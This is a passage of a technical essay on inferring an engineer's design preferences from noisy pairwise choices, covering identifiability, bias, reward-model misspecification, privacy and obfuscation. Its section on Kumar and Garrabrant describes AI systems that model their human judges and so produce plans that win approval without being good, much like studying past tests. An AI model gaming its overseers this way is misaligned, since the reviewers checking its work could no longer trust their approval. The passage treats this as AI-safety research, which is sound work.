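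The ranking also depends on how often the tool asks about each pair. If it asked about A and B twice as often as about each of the other pairs, the same model would rank A first, even though nothing about the engineer had changed. More answers would not correct the error, because the fitted ranking is already the one that unlimited data would give.

Maximum score estimation doesn't assume equal precision, so it would correctly rank A above B and B above C. If there are no defaults and the designer gives every pair some attention, choices made with unequal attention still show which design is better, but not by how much.

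### Utility, attention and defaults

Choice probabilities alone cannot separate all three parts of the formula, even if a method drops the Bradley–Terry model. Each pair supplies one number, its log odds, but the formula has three unknowns. An observer can take any utilities and any precisions, then choose each default to match the observed log odds. The three engineers below all make the same choices as in the last example.

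| Utilities of A, B, C | Precision for AB, AC, BC | Default for AB, AC, BC |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.08, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.4, 2.4, 3 |

The first two engineers agree on the ranking but not on how much better A is. The third prefers C but has habits strong enough to hide that preference. As Xing points out, we can't tell the three engineers apart by using a larger model or collecting more answers of the same kind. A prior belief about the engineer might favour one explanation, but the choices would provide no further evidence for it.

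An observer can remove some defaults through the way the tool presents options. If the tool shows each pair equally often in both left–right orders and averages the two log odds, a constant preference for the left side cancels. This doesn't remove a preference for familiar shapes, because that preference follows the design to whichever side it appears on.

### Hard because close, and hard because hidden

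An engineer may split their choices evenly between two brackets because the brackets are about equally good, or because one has a serious weakness that is hard to find, such as a fatigue problem on page 40 of a simulation report. Xing describes the first kind of pair as "hard because close" and the second as "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry model treats both as small utility gaps.

This distinction matters because a wrong recommendation does little harm when two designs are nearly tied, but can do a lot when a real difference between them is hidden. A tool that stops asking questions once it estimates that two designs are close would stop in both cases.

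Collecting more answers is an inefficient way to compensate for low attention. Suppose the utility gap is 5, but the engineer's precision for this pair is only 0.02. Their product is 0.1, and the observer needs about 540 answers to tell which bracket is better with 95% confidence. If a clearer display raised the precision to 0.2, about six answers would be enough. At a precision of zero, no number of answers would help. Xing also proves that choosing the next question cleverly doesn't remove this limit if attention stays the same, because the limit depends on the total information that reaches the person, not the number of answers.

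### A test on chatbot votes

Xing looked for signs of unequal attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The data had 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. After Xing removed ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, and kept the largest connected group, 15,001 votes remained, covering 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

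The test splits the log odds into a part that a single scale can represent and a cyclic part that it can't, then measures the cyclic part's share of the total squared size. This share was 31% in the bracket example and 4.2% for the votes. Random variation alone would produce some cycles, so Xing generated 2,000 artificial sets of votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. Their average cyclic share was 2.5%, and only 0.8% had a share as large as the real one (p = 0.008).

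This is good evidence that no single scale fits these votes exactly, but the misfit is small. Using the best single scale loses about 0.0034 bits per vote, or 0.0013 after correcting for sampling noise. The result depends somewhat on how ties are handled, which made up 31% of the original comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win for each side raises the p-value to 0.06.

The evidence that attention causes the cycles is much weaker. The votes come from many people and many prompts, and pooled votes can form cycles even if each person is consistent. The website also determined which models people compared. Xing found the largest cyclic share, 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, for coding prompts, where answers are hard to check. But that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088), and there was no excess for mathematical prompts, which can also be hard to check. Xing acknowledges that the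 votes do not establish attention as the cause. They are even weaker evidence about how one engineer's attention varies between designs.

Attention or skill differs between people. Xing also analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, so the true gap between the options was known. The most precise person's β was six times that of the least precise. Response times carried some information about the size of the gap, while single choices carried almost none. But the hard pairs in this task were all hard because the gap was small, not because it was hidden, so the experiment doesn't show that response times can distinguish these two kinds of difficulty.

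### Separating utility from attention

The impossibility result allows every pair to have its own attention and default, with no connection between one pair and the next. An observer who can connect them may learn much more. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, study people who know part of what each option is worth, such as its price, and have to pay attention to learn the rest. Under rational inattention, the default depends on the known part and on what the person expects to find. It doesn't depend on what is actually there. If only the hidden part changes, the default cancels, and

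cost of attention = change in hidden value / change in log odds.

Suppose two brackets have the same price, but the drawings of bracket A contain a detail that will either save or add €6 in assembly, with equal probability. The engineer picks A 82% of the time when the detail saves money and 18% when it adds cost. The log odds of picking A rise from −1.5 to 1.5 as the hidden value rises by €12, so a unit of information costs the engineer €4, and the precision is 0.25 per euro.

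Kristensen and Zhu prove that, with enough variation in the options, an observer can use a person's choices to identify both the utility from hidden features and the cost of attention, up to the usual arbitrary choice of zero and unit. This holds even if the person's expectations are wrong and the observer doesn't know them. Recovering the utility from known features requires either knowing those expectations or making stronger assumptions.

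The theorem's conditions are demanding. It covers menus of three or more options, so it doesn't apply directly to a tool that shows only pairs. Its basic version assumes that the observer records everything that affects the choice. The observer must also know which variables affect the known value, the hidden value and the cost of attention, which Kristensen and Zhu call a strong assumption. An engineer may have read one drawing carefully and only glanced at the next, and the observer can't tell from a log of clicks which features the engineer knew.

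People may also pay no attention at all. In the example, the engineer stops looking at the drawings once the brackets' prices differ by more than about €3.40, because learning about the detail is then not worth the effort. If attention cost €8 per unit instead of €4, this limit would fall to about €2.10. When the price difference exceeds the limit, the engineer always picks the cheaper bracket, so the choices contain no information about the value of the detail. An observer who wants to learn that value should therefore offer brackets with similar prices.

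Even without a full theory of attention, an observer can sometimes learn which comparisons are harder. Si studies models in which the probability of a choice depends on the utility gap divided by the difficulty of the pair. This amounts to Xing's formula without defaults. Choices between pairs don't determine the difficulties uniquely, but they can be enough to rank some of them. Suppose an engineer picks A over B 88% of the time, A over C 73% of the time, and B over C 60% of the time. The utility gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between A and B, yet the engineer chooses less consistently between A and C, so that pair must be harder to compare. By the same reasoning, an observer could tell that A and C are harder to compare than B and C in the earlier example, where the engineer picks B over C more reliably than A over C although A is the best of the three.

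This reasoning works for one person's choices but can fail for a log that pools choices from many people. Si reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people chose between every pair of 17 snacks. 84% chose KitKat over M&M's and 58% chose M&M's over fruit snacks, but only 61% chose KitKat over fruit snacks. If everyone had the same tastes, these percentages would suggest that KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare. But they would also occur if about half the people preferred chocolate, with most of that half liking KitKat best, and the other half preferred fruit.

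Of the 680 possible sets of three snacks, 41.8% violated the rule that the widest utility gap should produce the most consistent choices. Some of these violations may be due to chance, since each choice percentage comes from only 31 answers. A mixture of tastes among the people choosing could also explain all of them, even if every choice were equally difficult. To measure difficulty, an observer therefore needs repeated answers from the same engineer.

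A tool can also direct the engineer's attention by showing the same two brackets with and without the fatigue result highlighted. If highlighting moves the choices from an even split to 90% for one bracket, the difference was probably hidden before. But highlighting might also steer the engineer towards a bracket without telling them anything useful. In the experiment with the bars, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other went with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, even when the true gap was the same. People may look longer at what they are about to choose, so the looking may not have caused the choice. If it did, highlighting would change the default as well as the precision, and a shift in the engineer's choices would not show which change was responsible.

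## Systematic bias and the limits of modelling it

Some errors remain in an estimate no matter how many answers an observer collects. Suppose a tool shows each bracket with a data sheet that lists mass before cost, and the engineer gives the first figure one and a half times the weight they would give it on reflection. A saved kilogram is really worth €12 to this engineer, but each one now raises their log odds of picking a bracket by 9 instead of 6, while each extra euro still lowers them by 0.5. The observer divides 9 by 0.5 and concludes that a saved kilogram is worth €18.

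| Well-chosen answers | Standard error | Error from the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | €0.50 | €6 |
| 640 | €0.16 | €6 |
| 6,400 | €0.05 | €6 |

More answers only make the observer more confident in the wrong figure. If the tool then recommends paying €16 extra to save a kilogram, the engineer, who values a kilogram at €12, loses €4. Checking the log for inconsistency would not reveal the bias, because an unbiased engineer who values a kilogram at €18 would make exactly the same choices.

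*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar split for systems that learn from people's comparisons while relying on imperfect estimates of quantities that nobody observes directly. One term in its error bound shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. Another term is proportional to the error in those estimates and doesn't change with more comparisons.

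The observer could discover the data-sheet bias by printing cost first. The engineer would then overweight cost, the log odds would be 6 per kilogram and 0.75 per euro, and the estimate would drop from €18 to €8 per kilogram. With enough answers, the discrepancy would show that the layout matters, but not which layout, if either, reflects what the engineer wants. If the observer assumes that first place inflates either figure by the same factor, the true value is the geometric mean, √(18 × 8) = €12 per kilogram. That assumption is sensible, but it comes from the observer's views about people, not from the log.

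### A planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer could do without such assumptions. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner. The reward function corresponds to the utility function here, and the planner, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns it into behaviour. A pair is compatible with the person if applying the planner to the reward function gives exactly what the person does in every situation. They assume the observer already knows this behaviour perfectly, so more data cannot help.

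Every possible reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the observed behaviour, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever reward function it receives. For example, at least three explanations fit an engineer who always picks A over B and C, and B over C.

| Planner | Utilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| Rational: picks the design with the higher utility | 2, 1, 0 |
| Anti-rational: picks the design with the lower utility | −2, −1, 0 |
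| Indifferent: follows a fixed habit and ignores utility | 0, 0, 0 |

This is worse than the ambiguities researchers already knew about. An unknown constant or scale doesn't change which design is best, and an observer who has seen only a person's best choices can learn more by watching them in new environments. New environments need not help here, because an arbitrary planner can do anything in each of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does on the person's behalf, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour. Xing's result that choices alone can't separate utility, attention and defaults is a narrower version of the same problem.

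### Why simpler explanations don't win

Scientists often have more explanations than they need, and usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, known as Kolmogorov complexity. They then show that this preference fails:

1. Take any compatible pair, such as the true one. Running its planner on its reward function gives the behaviour, so a program for the behaviour need be only slightly longer than a program for the pair.
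2. Add a line that makes a planner return this behaviour for every reward function, and set the reward to zero. The program now describes the indifferent pair.
3. The indifferent pair is therefore never much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

The shortest program that produces the engineer's choices may well calculate the true utility function as an intermediate step. But the explanation that the engineer is indifferent can use the same program, treating all of it as a description of the engineer's habits.

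A similar trick reverses the goals attributed to the engineer. Putting one minus sign in front of the utility function and another inside the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. Favouring simpler programs therefore can't distinguish what the engineer wants from its exact opposite.

These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language that encodes the true pair as a single symbol. But they hold for any language that can express such basic operations briefly, as ordinary ones can. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help identify the true pair.

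Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is much more complex than the indifferent one, so an observer who preferred simpler explanations would reject it. A full account of someone's biases has to specify how strong each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and the same person may judge differently when the questions come in another order. This part of the argument is a conjecture and is weaker than the rest, but even a tie between a utility function and its negative is a serious problem for an observer.

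### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

To choose between the pairs, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No amount of observed behaviour can establish these assumptions. Two examples are "people usually pick what they prefer" and "the order of figures on a data sheet shouldn't matter". People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree, so they must share many such assumptions.

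Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win, judging by her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. These goals are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code might settle the question, provided the variables meant what their names suggest. With a real person, we would look at other hands, such as one where she knew Bob's cards, but interpreting them would already require normative assumptions.

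A tool can also create the preferences it reports. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the purchases that people really like the product. A tool would make a milder version of this mistake if it always showed mass first and then inferred from the engineer's choice of light brackets that the engineer cares a lot about mass.

### Learning a bias from tasks with known goals

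The theorem allows any planner, but an observer of design choices knows a good deal about people. Engineers who have to find the cheapest bracket generally look for a cheap one, so the anti-rational planner is not a serious possibility. An observer can also measure a bias using tasks with stated goals. Suppose the tool asks the engineer to choose brackets for a client who will pay exactly €12 to save a kilogram. If the choices imply €18 when mass comes first, the observer can estimate that the bias inflates the value by a factor of 1.5, then divide the value inferred from the engineer's own choices by that factor.

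Calibration works only if the bias is the same in both tasks, and it may not be. An engineer who knows the client's price can calculate the answer, so the bias might disappear in the calibration task and return when the engineer relies on intuition.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested the approach on simulated demonstrators moving around small mazes with rewards and penalties in some squares. Some demonstrators planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, planned around those temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise. A neural network learned how a demonstrator planned, and the observer then inferred the rewards from the demonstrator's behaviour. The table shows the average share of the maximum reward that the observer could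 collect by acting on its inferences.

| What the observer did | Reward collected |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann noise | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the bias helped, and the observer did not need known goals if it began by assuming that people are roughly rational. Without that assumption, the inferred rewards were nearly useless, yet the observer predicted behaviour best, getting 72% of the perfect planner's actions right in new mazes, compared with 60–64% for the other methods in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem can therefore arise in practice, and testing predictions on new choices won't necessarily reveal it.

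Using a flexible neural network also meant recovering less reward in some cases. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered only 87%. The exact algorithm, which assumed perfect planning, also did better on all five biased demonstrators without noise, recovering 88–99% against the network's 81–92%. But it often failed badly when demonstrators were noisy, collecting only 9% in two cases. Shah and colleagues suggest that ignoring a bias did so little harm because an observer could do nearly as well as possible by finding the best square and staying there, and most biased demonstrators eventually reached it. Errors matter more when estimating the price of a kilogram. Their networks also date from 2019, so learning a planner may sacrifice less reward now.

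### Fitting only the precision

An observer can keep the Boltzmann model and fit only the choice precision β, which is simpler than learning a whole planner. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using tasks with known goals. In their simulations, the person gave five responses for each of four known reward functions. The observer estimated β from these 20 responses, then used five more to infer an unknown reward function from 1,000 candidates.

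When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. The usual default of β = 1 did much worse when people made many mistakes. Setting β too high was more harmful than setting it too low, because a high β treats each mistake as strong evidence against the true utility function. An engineer choosing between two brackets whose utilities differ by 2 has a 12% chance of picking the worse one at β = 1, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance at β = 5, so an observer who assumes the higher value may discard the correct utility function after a single mistake. If the engineer never errs, the true utility function is among the best-fitting candidates at any β, and a low value only makes the observer more cautious.

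Fitting β also improved the results for some systematic biases, such as being short-sighted or focusing on the most intense moment of an experience, but not for being too optimistic or pessimistic. For optimism, the best value of β changed a lot from one reward function to the next, so a value from the calibration tasks didn't carry over well. Even where fitting helped, its results were often much worse than those from a correct model of the bias.

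Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately hard to use. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, where people chose almost perfectly. It helped most when the software could choose which type of feedback to request, because the fitted β reflected how unreliable the demonstrations were. The sample is very small, but the result is some reason to prefer comparing pairs of designs to harder tasks.

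Fitting β would not correct the data-sheet bias. In the calibration task, the engineer would often pick the wrong bracket for the client, so the observer would lower β and be less certain. But the estimate would still settle at €18 if the offers are spread evenly around that value.

### Detecting bias by intervening

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether an observer can tell that someone is biased by watching what they do. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and gradually learns which is best. Suppose brackets from two suppliers pass a fatigue test 80% and 60% of the time, and an engineer misreads a quarter of the passes as failures. The engineer sees pass rates of 60% and 45%, and chooses exactly as an accurate engineer would if those were the real rates.

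An observer who sees only the choices can't distinguish these two engineers. Biechy and colleagues prove this for any number of choices, and the classifiers they trained on 10,000 histories of each kind were right 50% of the time. In their simulations, an observer who also saw the real results could tell the users apart. A design tool often has such results on file, so it may be in a better position than an observer who sees only the choices.

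Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. A user with this bias tends to dismiss failures of an option they expect to succeed, and may keep choosing a bad option indefinitely. The observer can test for this by making the favoured option fail several times in a row and seeing whether the user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. In one simulated setting, the observer needed 16 rounds to classify about 95% of users correctly, or 27 if it couldn't dictate which option the user tried. Whether an observer can detect confirmation bias without intervening is an open question.

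The test can't detect the misread passes in the fatigue example, because that engineer reads every failure correctly. Biechy and colleagues also acknowledge that 16 forced failures would drive real users away, and they oppose fabricating results. Swapping two figures on a data sheet is much gentler, but the observer has to suspect the right bias before trying it.

### How accurate the model has to be

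No observer will have a perfect model of an engineer's biases, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong model does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward function is still well defined when the model of behaviour is wrong, but it may not be the person's own. Chan and colleagues found that treating biased planners as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring their behaviour, but the biases in that test were often strong.

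Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a discouraging result and a reassuring one. The discouraging result covers continuous actions, such as setting a bracket's thickness with a slider. For any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the observer's model in every situation, but whose goals the observer gets badly wrong, with a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible.

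The proof gives this person a quirk at exactly the observed settings. For example, if they have certain goals, they might be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to set the slider within a tiny interval around 5.137 millimetres. The interval is so narrow that the quirk barely affects their overall behaviour, but if the observer saw 5.137, that setting is very strong evidence about the person's goals that the model doesn't account for. Hong and colleagues think such a coincidence is unlikely in practice. The theorem also doesn't apply to a choice between two brackets.

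Their reassuring result assumes that the behaviour is strongly log-concave. Roughly, this means that as one goal becomes more important, an action that has become less likely doesn't become more likely again. The average squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

(2/c) × (divergence between the real behaviour and the model).

Here c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to the goals, and the divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error. With the data-sheet bias, for example, overweighting the first figure by 50% puts the value of a kilogram at €18, but overweighting it by 5% puts it at only €12.60.

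Hong and colleagues tested this in small mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They pooled the play of ten people, who tended to crash too early because they didn't allow enough for gravity, and had the observer infer the pad's location. The observer's error fell steadily as its model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards the way they really played. This is encouraging, but every model was a blend of perfect play and the real behaviour. The experiment with people didn't test models that were just as close to the real behaviour but wrong in some other way.

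*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is more pessimistic, partly because it measures error differently. Hong and colleagues used the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Doubling every reward can make that distance large without changing any preference, and two reward functions with tiny values can be very close yet imply opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate's distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all behaviour in the same order, 1 if they rank it in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

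Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model is robust to a bias exactly when the biased person behaves like an unbiased one with nearly the same preferences. Any wrong β meets this condition, as they had proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). This doesn't contradict Ghosal and colleagues, whose observer had only a few responses and a fixed list of candidates. An observer with unlimited data and no such list can make up for a wrong β by rescaling the utilities.

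Small mistakes about other parameters can matter much more. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how steeply a person discounts the future, the error is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5. Suppose an engineer values €1 next year at €0.95 today. Paying €1,000,000 now to receive €1,052,632 in a year has no net value to them, so adding this deal to a reward function doesn't change the choices it predicts. An observer who assumes €0.951 would conclude that the engineer values the deal at about €1,050, and with a big enough deal, this mistaken value would outweigh everything the engineer cares about. The same problem arises if the observer is slightly wrong about the consequences of the person's actions.

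An observer could exclude reward functions with such huge cancelling terms because they are strange, but Skalse and Abate point out that the observer must then be sure the true one is not among them. A choice between two finished brackets usually involves no sequence of steps, so these results matter more for tools that infer goals from a series of design decisions or from designs whose benefits arrive over many years.

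Their most worrying theorem applies to any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, including the Boltzmann model. However slightly real behaviour differs from the model, the inferred preferences could be almost the reverse of the true ones. But in a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they note that the proof relies on reward functions very close to zero, which may be unlikely. A person with such a reward function is nearly indifferent between all options. If an engineer picks A over B 50.1% of the time, a bias that moves the figure to 49.9% reverses the ranking. Choices split this evenly can't show on their own whether the engineer would care about the mistake.

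## Whether noise keeps a designer's goals hidden

There are reasons to prefer a design tool that can't work out what an engineer wants, although most engineers want one that can. A supplier who knew that an engineer would pay €12 to save a kilogram could charge €11.90 for it. A competitor who knew how a firm trades cost against weight could guess what its next product will look like. Some AI safety researchers worry more broadly that a system with a good model of what people approve of could win their approval for bad work.

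### The case for AI that doesn't model people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant developed this worry in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean roughly anything a system learns about what people want, approve of or do. They asked researchers to put more effort into AI that does useful work without such a model.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about checking an AI system's results. They imagine a system that designs a city's transit network, and people who test it on invented cities before they trust it with a real one. If the system has information about transport but none about these judges, a plan that looks good to them probably is good. If it also has a model of what they approve of, it may have found a plan that suits them better than it suits the city. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material.

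Suppose 30% of the brackets a tool proposes are good, and an engineer approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved bracket is then good 79% of the time. Now suppose another tool has learned exactly which brackets the engineer approves, and proposes only those. If 30% of its proposals are good, an approved bracket is good only 30% of the time, because the engineer approves every proposal.

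Even when a system has no model of humans, people can select for designs that fool them, because they fix systems whose results look bad and keep those whose results look good. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, since it acts only when someone revises the system.

Another worry is that a programmer could accidentally reverse the sign of a system's objective, which is probably less harmful when the objective concerns puzzles than when it concerns what people value. Information about people's mistakes and blind spots also makes them easier to manipulate. And if a system accurately represents someone's values and tries to satisfy them, outsiders can make threats against what that person values.

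The argument about checking applies even to a tool that only learns how an engineer trades mass against cost, though its model of the human is tiny and most of these dangers seem remote. For example, an engineer who gives too much weight to whichever figure comes first on a data sheet might teach the tool that saving a kilogram is worth €18. When the tool recommends a bracket on that basis, the engineer checks it using the same kind of data sheet, repeats the bias and approves it.

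Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge drawbacks to doing without human models. Someone has to turn a vague wish into an exact specification, which usually leaves out something people care about. Even neutral-looking tasks carry some information about the people who set them. Modelling people may also be the best way to do some jobs. They conclude that it is important to do human modelling very well if it is a good idea, and best to avoid it entirely if it is not.

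*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a version of the idea called "STEM AI", which would restrict an AI system to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. One objection is that this limits oversight. If people judge a system's reasoning as well as its results, it learns about them from their feedback, but that feedback may also make the system safer. How much a system has to learn about people also depends on the task. It can calculate the stress in a bracket without knowing anything about the engineer, but it needs some information about the engineer to choose between a light bracket and a cheap one.

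### Errors as accidental privacy

Noise might seem to offer a compromise, in which the tool learns from the engineer's picks but the engineer's mistakes keep its model vague. Statisticians add noise on purpose for a similar reason. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed randomized response, a way to ask people embarrassing questions. In one version, a survey asks engineers whether they have ever signed off a part without checking it. Each engineer privately spins a wheel that tells them to give the true answer 75% of the time and the opposite answer 25% of the time. A "yes" from any one engineer proves little, but the survey can still recover the overall share. If 40% say yes, the true share is about

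(0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 2 × 0.25) = 30%.

Differential privacy, which computer scientists developed in the 2000s, quantifies this kind of protection. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully.

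In randomized response, an engineer whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 1 − p, where p is the flip rate, and one whose true answer is no says yes with probability p. The ratio is (1 − p)/p, so

ε = ln((1 − p)/p).

By Bayes' rule, differential privacy limits how much one answer can change an observer's log odds about the truth. A designer who randomly gives the opposite of the true answer 10% of the time has a kind of differential privacy by accident, because one answer can multiply the observer's odds by at most 9.

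But the limits add up. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the basic result that k independent procedures, each with a limit of ε, have a combined limit of kε. Twelve answers at a 10% flip rate could therefore change the observer's odds by a factor of 9¹², or about 280 billion.

That would happen only if all twelve answers agreed. Usually some are wrong and cancel some of the right ones. Each right answer raises the log odds of the truth by ε and each wrong one lowers them by ε, so the average gain per answer is

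(1 − p)ε − pε = (1 − 2p) ln((1 − p)/p).

Suppose the observer wants to know whether weight or cost matters more to an engineer, and starts with even odds. The log-odds must rise by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1.

| Flip rate | Limit per answer (ε) | Average gain per answer | Answers for 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.76 | 4 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 0.55 | 13 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.08 | 85 |

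The last column divides 6.9 by the average gain. An observer who waits until the odds pass 1,000 to 1 needs slightly more answers, about 5, 14 and 90, because the evidence arrives one whole answer at a time.

The Novartis chemists had a flip rate of roughly 5–11%, at which three to five answers would be enough to reveal which of two options a designer prefers. Even at a flip rate of 40%, far higher than that of any expert group in the earlier studies, fewer than a hundred answers would be enough.

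The calculation assumes independent errors. If an error is the same every time, the observer learns nothing more by repeating the question. Google deliberately used this effect in a 2014 system for collecting statistics from its Chrome browser. The system stored a randomized version of each user's answer and reused it. A designer's persistent errors usually give less protection than Google's system did, because the observer can ask about new pairs of options.

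Whoever runs a deliberate privacy system can also set a privacy budget, which is a maximum for the total ε, and stop releasing results once they reach it. A designer has no such limit, because a design tool keeps asking questions until it has learned enough. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) was written for organizations that have to judge vendors' promises about privacy. A vendor who relied on human error could hardly make such a promise, because nobody can fix an engineer's flip rate in advance.

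### Strong goals leak first

Human noise depends on the true answer, unlike the wheel's noise in randomized response, which is the same whatever the answer is. Under the logit model, ln((1 − p)/p) equals β times the utility gap, so the limit on how much an answer can reveal rises in proportion to the strength of the engineer's preference. The table shows four preferences that one engineer might have.

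| Preference | β × gap | Flip rate | Answers for 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal over plastic | 5 | 0.7% | 2 |
| Light over cheap | 2 | 12% | 5 |
| Fewer bolts | 0.5 | 38% | 56 |
| Matt finish over gloss | 0.1 | 47.5% | 1,400 |

The noise keeps the engineer's taste in surface finish private for over a thousand questions, but two answers reveal the preference for metal, which a competitor would care about much more.

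Slips make strong preferences slightly harder to infer. If the engineer clicks the wrong button 2% of the time regardless of the brackets, no single answer can multiply an observer's odds by more than 49. Two answers that agree can still multiply them by about 2,400, which is enough to show which option the engineer prefers. The size of a strong preference is harder to learn than its direction. A supplier could quickly learn that the engineer won't accept plastic, but would need many more picks to learn what discount would change the engineer's mind.

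### Hiding on purpose

A designer who wants privacy can do better by obfuscating deliberately than by making random mistakes. In *Obfuscation maximization-based decision-making*, Chorus, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2021) modelled a person who chooses so as to leave an observer as uncertain as possible. They distinguish this from deception, which aims to lead the observer to a particular wrong conclusion.

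The model has the observer start with equal probabilities for every possible set of attribute weights w, watch one choice a, and update by Bayes' rule using the logit model. The remaining uncertainty is the entropy

H(a) = −Σ P(w | a) log₁₀ P(w | a),

where the sum covers every possible w. A person who cares only about hiding picks the option with the highest H. A more realistic person gives up some utility for some entropy, by choosing the option for which u(a) + γH(a) is highest, where γ is how much they value privacy.

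In one example, a politician votes on three plans for tourism in a beautiful region. One scores 3 for the economy and 0 for nature, another scores 0 and 3, and a compromise scores 1.5 on both. The politician may give each aim a weight of 0, 1 or 2, so there are nine possible combinations and the starting entropy is 0.95. A vote for either extreme plan reduces the entropy to 0.77, but a vote for the compromise reduces it only to 0.89. A politician who cares equally about both aims loses no utility by choosing the compromise. If the economy has a weight of 2 and nature a weight of 1, the compromise has a utility of 4.5 and the economic plan 6, so the politician gives up 1.5 in utility by choosing the compromise to hide these weights.

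An engineer could use the same strategy by picking the bracket of middling weight and price. Chorus and colleagues suggest that people may favour compromise options partly because they want to hide their goals. An observer who ignored this possibility would conclude that the engineer probably cares equally about weight and price.

An experiment tested whether people can hide their goals effectively by having 62 students play a game in pairs. In each of ten rounds, both players saw a grid of five rules and five actions, showing which actions each rule allowed. One player secretly received a rule and had to pick one of the three actions it allowed. The other player, the observer, could then guess the rule. The player with the rule earned €10 if the observer did not guess and nothing if the observer did, even if the guess was wrong. The observer earned €5 for not guessing, €10 for a correct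 guess and nothing for a wrong one.

Players chose the action with the highest entropy 59% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the most revealing action only 9% of the time. Observers guessed in 17% of cases and were right in 37% of those, so guessing would have earned them €3.70 on average, less than the €5 for staying silent. A simple rule of thumb explains much of the players' success, since 90% of the actions they chose fitted at least as many rules as any other available action.

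The game shows that people can hide what guides their choices when someone pays them to, but it doesn't show that engineers do so at work. The players were students on a statistics course about choice, and they were hiding a rule they had on a card rather than their own preferences. Each rule governed only one choice.

A goal is harder to hide when it governs many choices. Sandorf, Chorus and van Cranenburgh note in *An introduction to the obfuscatoR package* that an observer who sees several actions uses the conclusions from one as the starting point for the next. Their first example has four rules and five actions, and the player's rule allows actions 1, 2 and 4. Action 4 hides the rule best, leaving three rules equally likely. If the player later picks action 2 under the same rule, only two rules remain possible, and action 1 would then leave only the true one. A player who always picked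 action 4 would reveal nothing more, but an engineer choosing among new brackets in every question can't keep giving the same answer.

### What an observer can use besides picks

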